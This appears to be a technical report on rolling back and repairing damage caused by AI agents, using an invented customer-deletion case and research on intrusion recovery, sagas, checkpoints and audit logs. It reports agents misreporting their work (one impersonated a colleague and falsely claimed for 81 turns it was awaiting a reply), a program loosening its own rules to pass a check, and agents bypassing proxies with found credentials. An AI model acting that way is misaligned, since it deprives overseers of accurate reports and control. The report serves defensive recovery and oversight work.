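Some actions no longer make sense after a repair, such as an edit to a page the attacker had created. Warp queues these conflicts and asks the user at the next login how to resolve them. It can't take back private data that an attacker has already seen.

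### Replaying everyone's requests

A company that can redo everything doesn't need to track dependencies. Brown and Patterson built a system that does this for a mail server (*Undo for Operators*, 2003). A proxy program between the users and the server records each request before the server processes it. Recovery has three steps, which they call rewind, repair and replay. The operator returns all storage to a moment before the trouble, fixes whatever was wrong, and has the proxy send the recorded requests again. The operator can also remove a harmful request from the record before the replay.

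The proxy records what users asked for, so the replay can succeed even if the faulty server mishandled the requests. In a test with 10,000 simulated users, the rewind took almost ten minutes. The storage hardware's own restore function needed only eight seconds, but the operator can't reverse it. The replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the original requests had arrived, so 83 minutes of peak traffic would take about 64 minutes to replay. Until the recovery finishes, incoming mail has to wait, and users can read their mailboxes but not change them.

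In the invented case, the company would rewind to 14:00, remove the deletion, and replay the merges, sign-ups and orders without resending the emails. The six sign-ups would fail because the old accounts would exist again. Brown and Patterson's system checks for results that differ from what users originally saw and, for most of them, leaves an explanation in the user's mailbox. The company would still have to decide which account should own the seven orders.

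### Whether the assumptions hold for agents

All four systems depend on records that the harmful action could not alter. GUI Testing Wiki's *intrusion recovery for database backed web applications* summarises Warp's assumptions, and the original papers give the rest:

| System | What it covers | What must remain trustworthy | Cost in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo for Operators | One mail service | The proxy, its log and the storage | 62 to 484 milliseconds per typical session, 0.45 GB a day per 1,000 users |
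| Taser | Files on one machine | The kernel and the logger | Up to 7.4% lower throughput, 1.9 GB a day under light load |
| Retro | One machine | The kernel, file system, checkpoints and logs | 35% to 127% longer running time, 4 to 150 GB a day |
| Warp | One web application | The web server, database, language runtime and log | 24% to 27% lower throughput, 2 to 3.2 GB a day |

A company can probably meet these conditions on the agent's own machine. Goel and colleagues defended their trust in the kernel partly by noting that it accounted for only about a tenth of known vulnerabilities in three versions of Linux. An agent with administrator rights may not need a vulnerability to tamper with the kernel, but Taser's logger also came with protections that stop programs from loading kernel modules or writing to the kernel's memory.

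The proxy is easier to avoid. Kim and colleagues point out that Brown and Patterson's approach cannot handle an intruder who logs in to the server directly, and an agent that has found the database password can bypass the proxy in the same way.

The assumptions fit much less well when the agent works through outside services. If the customer database were on another server, Retro on the agent's machine would have recorded only the network traffic at 14:07. During the repair, it would detect that this traffic should never have been sent and prompt the administrator to choose whether to ignore the difference, resend something or deal with it by hand. The administrator would still have to do all the work of restoring the customer records.

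A later system, Aire, passes repairs from one web service to another. Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich (2013), in *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services*, report that it recovered from four realistic attacks. In one application, it used 19% to 30% more processor time and 6 to 9 KB of storage per request. But developers have to adapt each application to Aire, and an outside mail provider is unlikely to do that for one customer. Ordinary service logs also tend to record changes more fully than reads, and dependency tracking requires both.

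Agents are hard to track because everything they read goes into one conversation, so a single damaged record could make all their later actions suspect. Taser had a similar problem with web server processes that serve many users in turn. In the weak-password incident, the strict rule wrongly undid 11 changes when it treated each connection separately, and 415 when it treated each process as one unit. Under the lenient rule, the number rose from 0 to 125. Starting a new conversation for each task would create similar boundaries for an agent, though notes carried between tasks would weaken them. *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay* describes the related difficulty of linking an attack's separate sessions.

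A company can rerun queries and ordinary code, but a model may act differently the second time, so people should review what other agents did with damaged data. For most companies, selective repair will mean doing part of what Warp does by hand, using a separate copy of the database and a set of queries.

### Choosing a saved state that is fit to use

Even a selective repair needs a starting copy, and software that automatically picks the newest may pick a bad one. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, distinguish the newest saved state from the newest state that current evidence supports using. Suppose an agent saves an approved document as version A, saves version B with an edit that fails a required check, and then crashes. Recovery should start from A, even though B is newer.

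They tested this in four scripted cases and in 20 where a language model had written the faulty version. A program that always restored the newest state chose the rejected version all 24 times, while their own program, which followed the recorded approvals, chose the approved version every time. Both programs restored their chosen files exactly, and every run ended with a valid result because a later step repaired the document. Checking only the final document would not have shown that half of the recoveries started from a rejected version.

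Besides restoring a state, a recovery program has to decide whether the next action is safe. For another test, Zhang and Liu wrote 18 cases. The program was supposed to continue in six of them, stop in six because the evidence for every saved state had expired, and stop in the other six because an earlier action might already have taken effect outside the system. The program ran each case twice and decided correctly all 36 times.

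These perfect scores mean the programs followed the rules the researchers gave them. The tests don't cover deciding which states are sound, which is much harder in practice. In the invented case, the newest saved state, the 15:00 snapshot, is the wrong one, and even the side copy from 14:07:00 is suitable only as a source for the missing rows.

### Restoring 300 customers when six have come back

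Comparing the side copy with the live database identifies the 300 missing customers. The records of the 294 who have not registered again can be restored immediately.

When a user has recreated a file that an intruder deleted, Taser keeps the new file and restores the old one beside it with a version number added to the name. Nothing is lost, but doing the same with customer accounts would split a customer's orders between two accounts, even if the database accepted both with the same email address.

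Merging each pair is usually better, but someone has to choose which details to keep. The old account has the customer number and order history, while the new one may have a more recent postal address. The customer may also have opted out of marketing in only one of the accounts. The seven new orders must move to the old customer numbers. If one of the six email addresses is a shared office mailbox, the new account may belong to a different person, who would see a colleague's orders after a merge.

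An employee who can contact the customers should settle these six cases. Alternatively, the company could do as Warp did and keep the old records separate until it can ask each customer at their next login. If all six pairs are genuine matches, the database will again have the 4,960 customers it had just before the deletion, along with all 180 orders.

The staff should save a copy of the live database before changing anything. Brown and Patterson's system does this before each rewind so that the operator can reverse the rewind. They should also make all the changes in one transaction, because orders are still arriving and nobody should be able to use a half-repaired customer table.

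### Who decides on the repair, and who checks it

An agent can do much of the preparation, such as comparing the copies, drafting the commands that restore the 294 customers, and listing the differences between the six pairs of accounts. This is useful because a person can check a proposed command before it runs.

Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs gives good reason not to let the agent certify the result. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a file was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

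A check can also fail because the program being tested supplies the standard. In an experiment by Zhang and Liu, a tampered program loosened the rules it was supposed to follow and then took a forbidden step. The checking software had copied its rules from that program, so it compared the run with the loosened rules and accepted it. When the researchers used a copy of the rules saved before the program started, the check rejected the same behaviour, though it did not prevent or reverse the forbidden step. A company should likewise write down the expected result of a repair before the agent proposes one, and keep it where the agent can't edit it.

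The person responsible for the customer data should decide what the correct state is, including whether the 40 merges were right in the first place. A database administrator can then run the approved commands from an account the agent cannot use, first on a branch or side copy and then on the live database. Someone who did not write the commands should check the outcome each time:

| Check | Expected result | Evidence |
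|---|---|---|
| Customers deleted at 14:07 who are back | 300, with 294 identical to their old records and six merged as approved | Side copy and the list of decisions |
| Duplicates merged at 14:05 that are still absent | 40 | Database log |
| Orders placed from 14:07 to 15:30 that belong to an existing customer | 180 | Live database saved before the repair |
| Changes that the approved plan doesn't include | 0 | Copies from just before and just after the repair |

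The last check would catch a script that restored the right customers but also overwrote other customers' new addresses. If other users are working during the repair, the checker has to use the database's log to exclude their changes. Once all four checks pass, the database is correct, although the agent's emails are still in 25 inboxes.

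## Effects that rollback cannot undo, and resuming safely

The agent's 25 emails are now on mail servers that the company does not control. A rollback can restore only data that the company has copied and is allowed to overwrite. A payment changes a bank's records and an order changes a supplier's, and neither firm will roll back its database because a customer's agent made a mistake. These effects stay outside the recovery boundary, however good the company's snapshots are.

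If the staff restored the agent to its state at 14:08, it might send the emails again because it would have no record of them.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

| Kind of effect | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restore the earlier state | A row deleted from the company's own database |
| Compensable | Take a new action that offsets the first | A payment, offset by a refund |
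| Irreversible | Limit the harm and warn the people affected | A confidential document that a stranger has read |

The same action can move from one kind to another. An email is reversible while it waits in the company's queue, but after delivery the company can only send a correction. A hotel may allow free cancellation until the day before and charge the full price after that. Compensation is also rarely exact. After a refund, for example, a transaction fee may remain, and both the charge and the refund stay on the customer's statement. Before giving an agent a tool, the company should work out how to offset each of the tool's actions and how long that remains possible.

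### Sagas

The usual method for compensable effects comes from database research. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, wanted to stop long transactions from holding up short ones. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, in which each step commits separately. The database then guarantees that either all the steps finish or compensating transactions amend the ones that ran. If T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the steps, C₁ and C₂ are the compensations for the first two, and T₃ fails, the system runs:

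T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

A saga compensates for its completed steps in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* applies sagas to a trip whose parts belong to separate services with separate databases. If the car booking fails, the program cancels the hotel and then the flight.

Other people can see each step's effects as soon as it commits, and they may act on them before any compensation runs. In the invented case, six customers had registered again before anyone noticed the deletion. It therefore makes sense to delay any step that has no compensation until all the others have succeeded.

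A programmer normally writes a saga's steps and compensations in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. The company can still write a compensation for each tool, but it needs a reliable list of the calls that ran. If it took that list from the agent's report, it would reverse the 40 correct merges and do nothing about the deletion and the emails.

### Holding messages until a check has passed

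Software can keep an outgoing message reversible for longer by holding it back. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built *Cordon*, a system that treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. The agent's file changes go into a separate working copy, and its messages and other outgoing requests go into an outbox. Each outbox entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results it drew on, the approval it needs and whether it has been sent. Cordon then checks the whole task. If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the outbox entries. Otherwise, it discards both.

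Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. An agent may be allowed to read a log, summarise it and post the summary to colleagues, but the result is a leak if the log contained a password. In another test, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but deleted more files than the policy allowed, so Cordon discarded the deletions. A similar limit on customer records would probably have stopped the agent from deleting 300 customer records.

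Chen and colleagues tested an agent on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, it broke the policy in all 45. Imitations of existing defences prevented 14 violations, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. They built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so this result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar risks.

After a crash, Cordon keeps unsent messages in the outbox and resends a message only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not go through. If the crash interrupted a series of commands, a person has to review what happened.

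Like delayed deletion, delaying emails without checking them works only if people notice the mistake in time. If the company had held the emails for an hour, they would have gone out at 15:09, 21 minutes before anyone noticed the missing customers. A 90-minute delay would have lasted until 15:39, leaving the staff nine minutes to cancel the emails. A delay that long is acceptable for a newsletter but not for a password reset. Delaying emails also doesn't help if the agent can reach the mail server by another route.

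### Request identifiers that prevent a second payment

Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection drops before the reply arrives. If it tries again, it may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the bill may remain unpaid. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains how Stripe, a payments company, handles this. The sender attaches a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, to the request. Stripe saves the result of the first request with that key, whether it succeeded or failed. If another request arrives with the same key, Stripe returns the saved result, or an error if the request's details have changed.

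This protection expires. Stripe may remove a key after 24 hours and then treats any request with that key as new. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore tells senders to retry within 24 hours of the original request, and after that to stop retrying and find out what happened. Lead Bank keeps its keys valid for 48 hours. Neither period is long enough to protect a company that restores an agent from a three-day-old checkpoint and lets it repeat a payment.

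A rollback can also erase the idempotency key if the harness created it after the checkpoint. Stripe suggests using random keys, so the harness cannot recreate the lost one. It will create a new key when it retries, and Stripe will accept the payment a second time. The harness should either store the key where the rollback cannot reach it or derive it from something permanent, such as the invoice number. The model should not choose the key, because it might choose a different one on the second attempt.

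Without an identifier, recovery is unsafe whether the agent acts first or saves its progress first. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed outside resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the save. When the action came first, 90 of the 96 went wrong after recovery, typically because the agent repeated it. When the save came first, 93 went wrong, typically because the agent skipped an action that had never happened. These rates apply only to failures at exactly that moment, which are presumably much rarer in practice.

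### What to do about the 25 emails

Suppose the emails told 25 customers that the company had removed their duplicate accounts. Staff get the recipients and text from the mail service's log, then compare the recipients with the list of deleted customers. They find that 15 had duplicates, so the message to them is true. The other ten are among the 300 customers whom the agent wrongly deleted.

The ten customers who received false information need a correction, but if it goes out before staff have restored their accounts, it will be false too. Sending it to all 25 would confuse the 15 who received accurate information. Some of the six customers who registered again may have done so because of the email, so the employee who contacts them about their two accounts can explain the mistake at the same time.

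Each correction should have its own identifier, made from the incident and customer numbers. If the mail service ignores such identifiers, the company's own outbox has to check them before sending anything. An agent can draft the text, but a person should approve it and handle the replies.

A correction would be far less useful if the emails had revealed one customer's details to another. The company could not undo the disclosure, so it would have to warn the affected customers and possibly a regulator.

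### Planarian's combined rollback

Most rollback systems restore an agent's files but not the outside services it has changed. *PLANARIAN* (Guo et al., September 2026) describes a system that tries to restore both. The system saves a "statepoint", which covers the agent's files, its running programs and its position in the list of requests it has sent to an outside service.

For the local part, Planarian runs the agent's commands in a sandbox. It takes a copy-on-write snapshot of the files and saves only the parts of the programs' memory that changed since the last statepoint. It briefly freezes the sandbox and waits for unfinished requests, so the saved files, programs and request position all belong to the same moment.

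A proxy handles the outside service. The current version supports databases, and it turns each of the agent's changes into a transaction with three parts:

1. Save the rows that the change will affect.
2. Make the change.
3. Record the keys of the affected rows.

The saved rows let the proxy restore anything the agent deletes or edits, and the recorded keys let it remove anything the agent adds. During a rollback, Planarian stops the sandbox, applies these compensating actions in reverse order, and then restores the files and programs.

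If Planarian had saved a statepoint after the merges at 14:05, a rollback to it would have restored the 300 customers and kept the 40 merges. It would also have left the 180 orders alone, because the proxy reverses only changes the agent made through it. The result would have been very close to the state the staff had to construct by hand.

| Tasks | Time added by Planarian | Time added by full snapshots |
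|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks, including rollback of the database | 3% | Not tested |

Guo and colleagues measured this overhead by recording agents' actions and replaying them with and without Planarian. Database requests took 1.3 times as long through the proxy, but this added less than 0.3% to the total time. The overhead is low mainly because Planarian takes most snapshots while the agent is waiting for the model's next reply. A faster model would leave less waiting time for taking them.

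### Who controls the proxy, and what if compensation fails?

Requests go through Planarian's proxy only if the harness lists the proxy in place of the real service. If the harness or the agent makes a change without going through the proxy, the proxy saves no rows for it, and a later rollback would appear to succeed but leave the change in place. As with a tool gateway, only the proxy should hold the database password, and the agent must not be able to alter the proxy's undo log. The company should also keep its own record of rollbacks, since Planarian lets the agent start one.

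The proxy refuses any request that it cannot compensate. This makes recovery easier, but an agent behind it could not have sent the 25 emails, or any legitimate ones. A company whose agents need to write to customers would have to combine Planarian with something like Cordon's outbox.

Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is using, which is often untrue in a company database. In the invented case, the six customers who registered again already have new accounts, so the database might reject their old rows. If the proxy inserted all 300 rows in one statement, the database might reject all of them.

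Guo and colleagues do not explain what Planarian does when a compensating action fails. A failure partway through would leave the database partly restored while the agent's files remained in their newer state. The safest response would be to keep the agent stopped, record which compensations had succeeded and pass the rest to a person. Compensations should also be safe to repeat, in case the connection drops during one. Setting a row to its saved values meets this requirement, but a refund is safe to repeat only if the request carries an identifier.

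### Five ways a restored agent can go wrong

A rollback can work exactly as designed and still leave an agent acting on facts that are no longer true. Wu and colleagues identify five ways this can happen:

| What goes wrong | Example | Share of test runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the agent relies on | An agent records that a settings file passed its checks. After a crash, the record returns, but the system rebuilds the file from an old template. | 67.2% |
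| The restored parts come from different moments | An agent fixes a file and records that the tests passed. Recovery restores the test result together with the unfixed file. | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list still includes an employee who has since left, and the agent sends that person confidential documents. | 11.4% |
| A repeated step turns out differently | A test that samples cases at random finds a fault. After a rollback it samples other cases and passes. | 67.7% |
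| The agent loses its record of an outside action | An agent creates a password for a cloud service, then returns to an earlier state and creates another. The first stays active, but nobody is tracking it. | 2.3% |

The percentages come from 347 tasks. Most were command-line work, and the rest involved databases, operating systems and a simulated household. Wu and colleagues ran every task on five systems, for 1,735 runs in total. In each run they picked a checkpoint at random, restored it with the system's own rollback function and repeated the later steps where necessary. Language models analysed the results, and the researchers checked them all by hand, finding that 98.7% of the reported failures were real.

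LangGraph and CrewAI save the framework's own records, Hermes and Cline save project files, and E2B saves a whole sandbox, including its memory. This table shows how many of the 347 runs on each system had each failure:

| System | Omitted state | Mixed moments | Changed world | Different repeat | Lost record of outside action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
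| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |

Saving the whole sandbox eliminated the first two failures, but E2B still had the other three. The systems make checkpoints at different times, so the table is not a fair ranking of them.

The high percentages probably include many harmless differences, because Wu and colleagues counted any difference that could make the task fail or alter its result. But few of the tasks involved lasting changes to outside services, so agents that send emails and make payments would probably lose track of an outside action in far more than 2.3% of runs.

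An attacker can also cause these failures on purpose. Wu and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on a restored agent. In one, the agent released malicious software as though it had passed its checks; in another, it forwarded mail from the wrong mailbox; and in the third, it made two payments under one approval. None of the attacks required tampering with a checkpoint. The researchers also tried to exploit a sample of 30 confirmed failures and succeeded with all of them.

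In the saved records, Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on the circumstances, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If an agent's notes in the invented case mentioned "the customers merged today", an agent restored the next morning could apply the phrase to different people. A simple remedy is to record the date and the customer numbers. The notes should also include the remaining steps and the conditions for success, so that a restored agent has less room to choose a different path.

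### What the agent should know after a rollback

A restored agent with no memory of its failed attempt may repeat it, while one that remembers everything may treat its undone changes as still in place. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid both problems. It saves the agent's conversation and project files together each time the model makes a decision. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind restores the conversation and files to that point, then adds the note to the conversation. It copies the earlier replies and tool results from its log instead of repeating those actions.

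Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 long engineering tasks, removing one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |

An incomplete rollback can be worse than no rollback. Agents that rewound without restoring the files, or without the note, did worse than agents that never rewound.

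Planarian keeps the whole conversation and adds a message describing the restored state and the outcome of earlier attempts. The 65.9% result suggests that removing the failed attempt from the conversation works better, but Zhuang and colleagues did not test Planarian's kind of message.

The agent also writes the note in AgentRewind. In these tests, a separate program told the agent which requirement it had failed, so it had good information about its mistakes. The agent in the invented case had no such check and might omit the emails from its note, as it did from its report. If it did, the restored agent would see no sign that it had already emailed the 25 customers, and AgentRewind could not recall those emails because it restores only project files.

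Facts about outside effects should therefore come from other records. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the harness write a record of every rollback that identifies the restored files, conversation and memory, and lists the effects that have already taken place. They also recommend counting how often the agent has used each approval, and keeping the count outside the conversation so that a rollback can't reset it. Writing a rollback record took their software a median of 14.9 microseconds and used about 479 bytes.

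If the company gave the agent more work after the repair, its instructions could include the following:

| What the agent needs to know | Where the company gets it |
|---|---|
| The staff restored 300 customers at 16:30, and the 40 merges still stand | Database log and the approved repair plan |
| 25 customers received an email at 14:09, and ten also received a correction | Mail service's log |
| The approval for the first merge task has been used | Approval system |
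| It must not delete customers without a person's approval | The person responsible for the data |

The agent's permissions should enforce the last rule too, because an agent may ignore an instruction.

### Leftover state inside the model

Correcting the conversation may not be enough to resume safely. As a language model reads text, it stores intermediate calculations in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text again for each reply. If an application deletes part of a conversation but keeps using the old cache, the deleted text can still influence the model.

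Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested this with an agent that had to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient. An earlier part of the conversation named a different recipient, and the application then deleted that part. They gave the model identical new text in two versions of the test, one with the old cache and one with a cache rebuilt from the remaining conversation.

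The model sent the document to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. Replacing only the wrong recipient's name in the deleted text with neutral words eliminated all 25 errors, so the length of the cache was not the cause.

The rate of 25 errors in 63 cases does not show how often agents err in ordinary use. The cases combine seven open-weight models, three sources for the deleted text and three degrees of forcefulness in its wording, and all concern the same choice of recipient. Two models chose wrongly in all nine of their cases, one in six, one in a single case, and three in none. Forceful wording made the error more likely, but models also made it in seven of the 21 cases where the deleted text merely mentioned the other recipient.

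The problem arises only when an application keeps a session's cache after a rollback. Some widely used software, such as vLLM, reuses a cached calculation only if the same text appears in the new request, so deleted text has no effect. Zhang and Yang did not test the hidden caches of commercial services, and it is unknown whether any of them have the fault.

Telling the model to distrust rejected content only reduced the errors from 25 to 14 in the 45 cases where the researchers tried it. Rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to the rollback point, and restoring an earlier copy each eliminated the errors. Zhang and Yang estimate that rebuilding one user's cache on a server with 64 users would take about a tenth of a second, compared with 6.5 seconds to rebuild everyone's.

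A company that uses a commercial model usually can't inspect the cache. Shah and Kathrotia suggest recording that the cache's state is unknown and resending the whole conversation without relying on anything the server has stored. In the invented case, the agent finished its run at 14:10, so there is no half-finished work to resume. If the employee wants it to look for more duplicates, the company should start a new session and give the agent the facts from the company's own logs.

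## Running costs and use in deployed agent platforms

Once the 300 customers are back, the company in the invented case still has to pay for the logs, snapshots and archives that made the repair possible, because it needs them for every run, including the many that go well. The storage is cheap, and most of the cost is staff time, partly because few agent platforms supply these records and copies themselves.

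### A monthly budget

Suppose the company's use of agents grows to 100,000 logged actions a day. A firm with 200 agents would reach that total if each agent logged 500 a day, and Wu and colleagues report that the IT services company Cognizant operates more than 200 agents. The customer database still takes up 100 GB, and users change 0.5 GB of it an hour.

With a hash chain, a Merkle tree and anchors, each log entry takes up about 512 bytes, so the log grows by 51.2 MB a day. The budget below also assumes that the full input and output of an action average 20 KB, and that the database writes 1 GB of change log an hour. The prices are round assumptions that a company should replace with its own: 2.5 cents a month to store a gigabyte, half a cent for 1,000 writes, $1 an hour for a test server and $100 an hour for staff. Anchoring on a rollup costs $2.30 a day at the price Bindschaedler and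 colleagues estimated. After the first year, the monthly bill would be:

| Item | Quantity | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log entries from the past year | 19 GB | $0.50 |
| Copying each entry separately to write-once storage | 3 million writes | $15 |
| Full inputs and outputs from the past year | 730 GB | $18 |
| Hourly snapshots from the past two days | 24 GB | $0.60 |
| Nightly full backups in a second account, 35 days | 3,500 GB | $88 |
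| Archive of the database's change log, 35 days | 840 GB | $21 |
| Anchors, one for every 100 entries | 30,000 anchors | $69 |
| Nightly restore test | 30 server hours | $30 |
| Staff time to read alerts and practise restores | 10 hours | $1,000 |
| Total | | About $1,240 |

Staff time makes up about 80% of the total cost. Storing all the data costs about $128 a month, and storage prices would have to rise almost eightfold before storage cost as much as staff time. Research papers measure the size of log entries to the byte, but the entries account for only 50 cents of the monthly storage cost. Sealing them takes only about five seconds of computing time a day.

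The table leaves out the initial work. Two weeks of one person's time would add $8,000, compared with about $15,000 for a year of running costs.

An expensive anchor could change this ranking. At Bindschaedler and colleagues' prices, anchoring the same batches directly on Ethereum would cost about $207,000 a month, more than 170 times all other costs combined.

Making a full backup every week instead of every night would save the company about $73 a month, less than the cost of an hour of staff time. This saving is not worthwhile, because a restore would then have to replay up to a week of changes, which took 13.4 hours instead of 1.4 in the earlier example.

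The way a harness stores conversations can affect the size of the log more than the number of actions does. Dai and colleagues found that two coding harnesses, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent, save the entire conversation again at every step. If each step adds b bytes and a run has n steps, a record that stores each step once takes up b × n bytes, while a record of this repetitive kind takes up

b × n(n + 1) / 2

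If each step's record repeats the text from all earlier steps, a run of 50 steps that each add 20 KB takes up 25.5 MB instead of 1 MB. A company with 2,000 such runs a day would store 51 GB daily instead of 2 GB, and the monthly cost of storing a year's inputs and outputs would rise from $18 to about $465. Dai and colleagues' software avoids this by keeping the first copy of any text of 256 bytes or more and replacing later copies with a short fingerprint. A company should make these replacements before chaining the entries, because changing them afterwards would break the chain.

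### Erasing a customer without breaking the log

Two weeks after the repair, one of the 300 customers whose records were restored asks the company to erase their personal data. The log entry for 14:07 includes the old contents of the deleted rows, so it contains this customer's name and address. If the staff delete the entry, the chain breaks at the next entry, and anyone who checks the log later can't tell a lawful erasure from tampering.

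The authorization gateway aiAuthZ avoids this by keeping personal details out of the chained part of the entry. Kodathala describes a log in which each row's fingerprint covers the decision and a digest (itself a fingerprint) of the content, but not the content itself. The arguments and results are in separate encrypted columns. To erase them, the software empties those columns, marks the row as redacted and adds a new entry that records the redaction. The chain still passes verification, and an auditor can see, for example, that the gateway allowed a deletion at 14:07 and that somebody later removed the details.

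Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, a term that usually means destroying an encryption key, but aiAuthZ removes the encrypted data instead. It could not erase one customer's data by destroying a key, because a single master key protects every customer's data.

Emptying a column in the live log doesn't remove the data from last week's backup or from the write-once copy, which nobody can change before its release date. If the company encrypts each customer's details with a separate key, it can make them unreadable in every copy at once by destroying that key. The keys need their own store, whose backups must expire quickly, because restoring an old backup could bring back a destroyed key.

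Separate keys also create a danger, because an agent that could delete them could make every backup of the customer data useless without touching the backups. Deleting keys therefore needs the same protection as deleting backups, with credentials the agent can't reach and a delay like the one Railway applies to deleted volumes.

The digests that remain in the chain can also reveal information. If a digest covers only a ten-digit phone number, anyone with the log can compute the digest of every possible number within minutes and look for the match. Adding a long random value to the content before computing the digest prevents this, provided the value is erased along with the content.

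Besides the log, the customer's details are in the side copy from 14:07:00 and the copy of the live database that the staff saved before the repair. The staff should delete both copies once they have checked the repair and no longer need them. The details are also in the nightly backups, which expire after 35 days. If the company restores a backup before then, the erased customer will reappear, so the staff need to keep a list of erased customer numbers outside the backups and use it to erase those customers again after every restore.

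Agents' own notes are harder to clean. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on agents that keep information between tasks. It found that "forgetting" usually means ranking an old item lower, so a suitable query can still retrieve it. One system lets users delete an item outright, but summaries made from that item remain.

The company cannot use a log entry to restore customers after erasing the entry's content. If it routinely clears old content, it should keep that content for longer than it usually takes to discover its mistakes.

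### Rollback in research

Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works, most of them published from 2023 to 2026, by what they do with an agent's stored information. One work can count under several headings:

| Operation | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving information | 269 | 62% |
| Updating it | 127 | 29% |
| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting it | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back | 27 | 6% |

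The 27 works counted under rollback address different problems. Some revert a fact in the agent's memory, some compensate for a half-finished workflow, and some try to undo an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider this last kind the most important and the rarest. None of the works specifically on handling stored information implements rollback directly.

The collection centres on agents' memory, and Ding and colleagues call it a scoped map, not a census. It probably leaves out much of the older research on databases and intrusion recovery that a company would use, so it is better evidence of what agent researchers have worked on than of what a company would need.

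Common tests of agents give developers little reason to make agents' actions easy to trace and undo. AppWorld and τ-bench put agents in simulated apps and customer service jobs, where they change stored data. According to Ding and colleagues, these tests score whether an action was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one. Leaving a complete trail for repairs therefore doesn't raise an agent's score.

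### Records and checkpoints in open frameworks

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and Cline. They found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Cline, moatless-tools and deepseek-harness earned partial credit for append-only audit logs, which their own software writes. The other thirteen had nothing comparable.

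Dai and colleagues also graded the frameworks' session records on a finer scale:

| Level | What the framework must have | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No lasting record, or one that the software rewrites or deletes in normal use | 14 |
| 1 | A record that one writer only adds to, with or without its own checksum | 2 |
| 2 | A second writer outside the framework, and a comparison of the two records | 0 |
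| 3 | The same, with an outside anchor | 0 |
| 4 | A ledger shared by several parties | 0 |

Aider and deepseek-harness are the only two frameworks at level 1. Aider's place is debatable because its chat history is an ordinary text file that the software happens never to rewrite. Cline has an audit log but is at level 0 because it rewrites or deletes its session records.

A language model did the grading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company also judged whether an outsider could check each framework's record. It agreed with the first model on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave none of them full credit. The two models disagreed on aider, which the second gave partial credit. People who regraded aider without seeing either model's answer agreed with the first model. Nobody regraded the other fifteen. Four of the frameworks were almost dormant,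 with five or fewer code changes in a year. The audit did not include Claude Code because its source code isn't public.

The audit covers only what a framework does by itself. A company can add a gateway or use its database's log, but that takes staff time, which dominates the budget. Even software that offers protection may leave it off by default. Dai and colleagues cite Dapr, a runtime for distributed applications, whose June 2026 release can detect tampering with a workflow's history only if that feature is turned on.

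Saving state for a rollback is much more common than keeping a checkable record. Wu and colleagues reviewed twelve checkpoint systems and grouped them by recovery boundary:

| Recovery boundary | What a rollback restores | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Framework state | Conversation, progress through the workflow, results and pending steps | LangGraph, CrewAI, LlamaIndex Workflows, Google ADK, Microsoft Agent Framework |
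| Workspace | Project files, sometimes with part of the conversation | Hermes, Cline, Gemini CLI, Claude Code |
| Whole environment | The sandbox's files, running programs and memory | E2B, CRAB, DeltaBox |

CRAB and DeltaBox are research systems that try to reduce the overhead of large checkpoints. Developers and companies can use the other ten systems today. Wu and colleagues found no general way in any of the twelve to tie a rollback to effects that an outside service had already committed. In the invented case, any of them might have restored the agent or its files but left the 300 customers deleted.

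The defaults vary widely, as these four systems show:

| System | When it saves a checkpoint | On by default? | Default retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | After each round of steps in the workflow | No, the developer sets up storage | No limit |
| Cline | After a file change or a command | Yes | No limit |
| Hermes | Before a file change or a command it recognises as destructive | No | 20 checkpoints per project and 500 MB in total |
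| E2B | When the developer's program requests one | No | Until someone deletes it |

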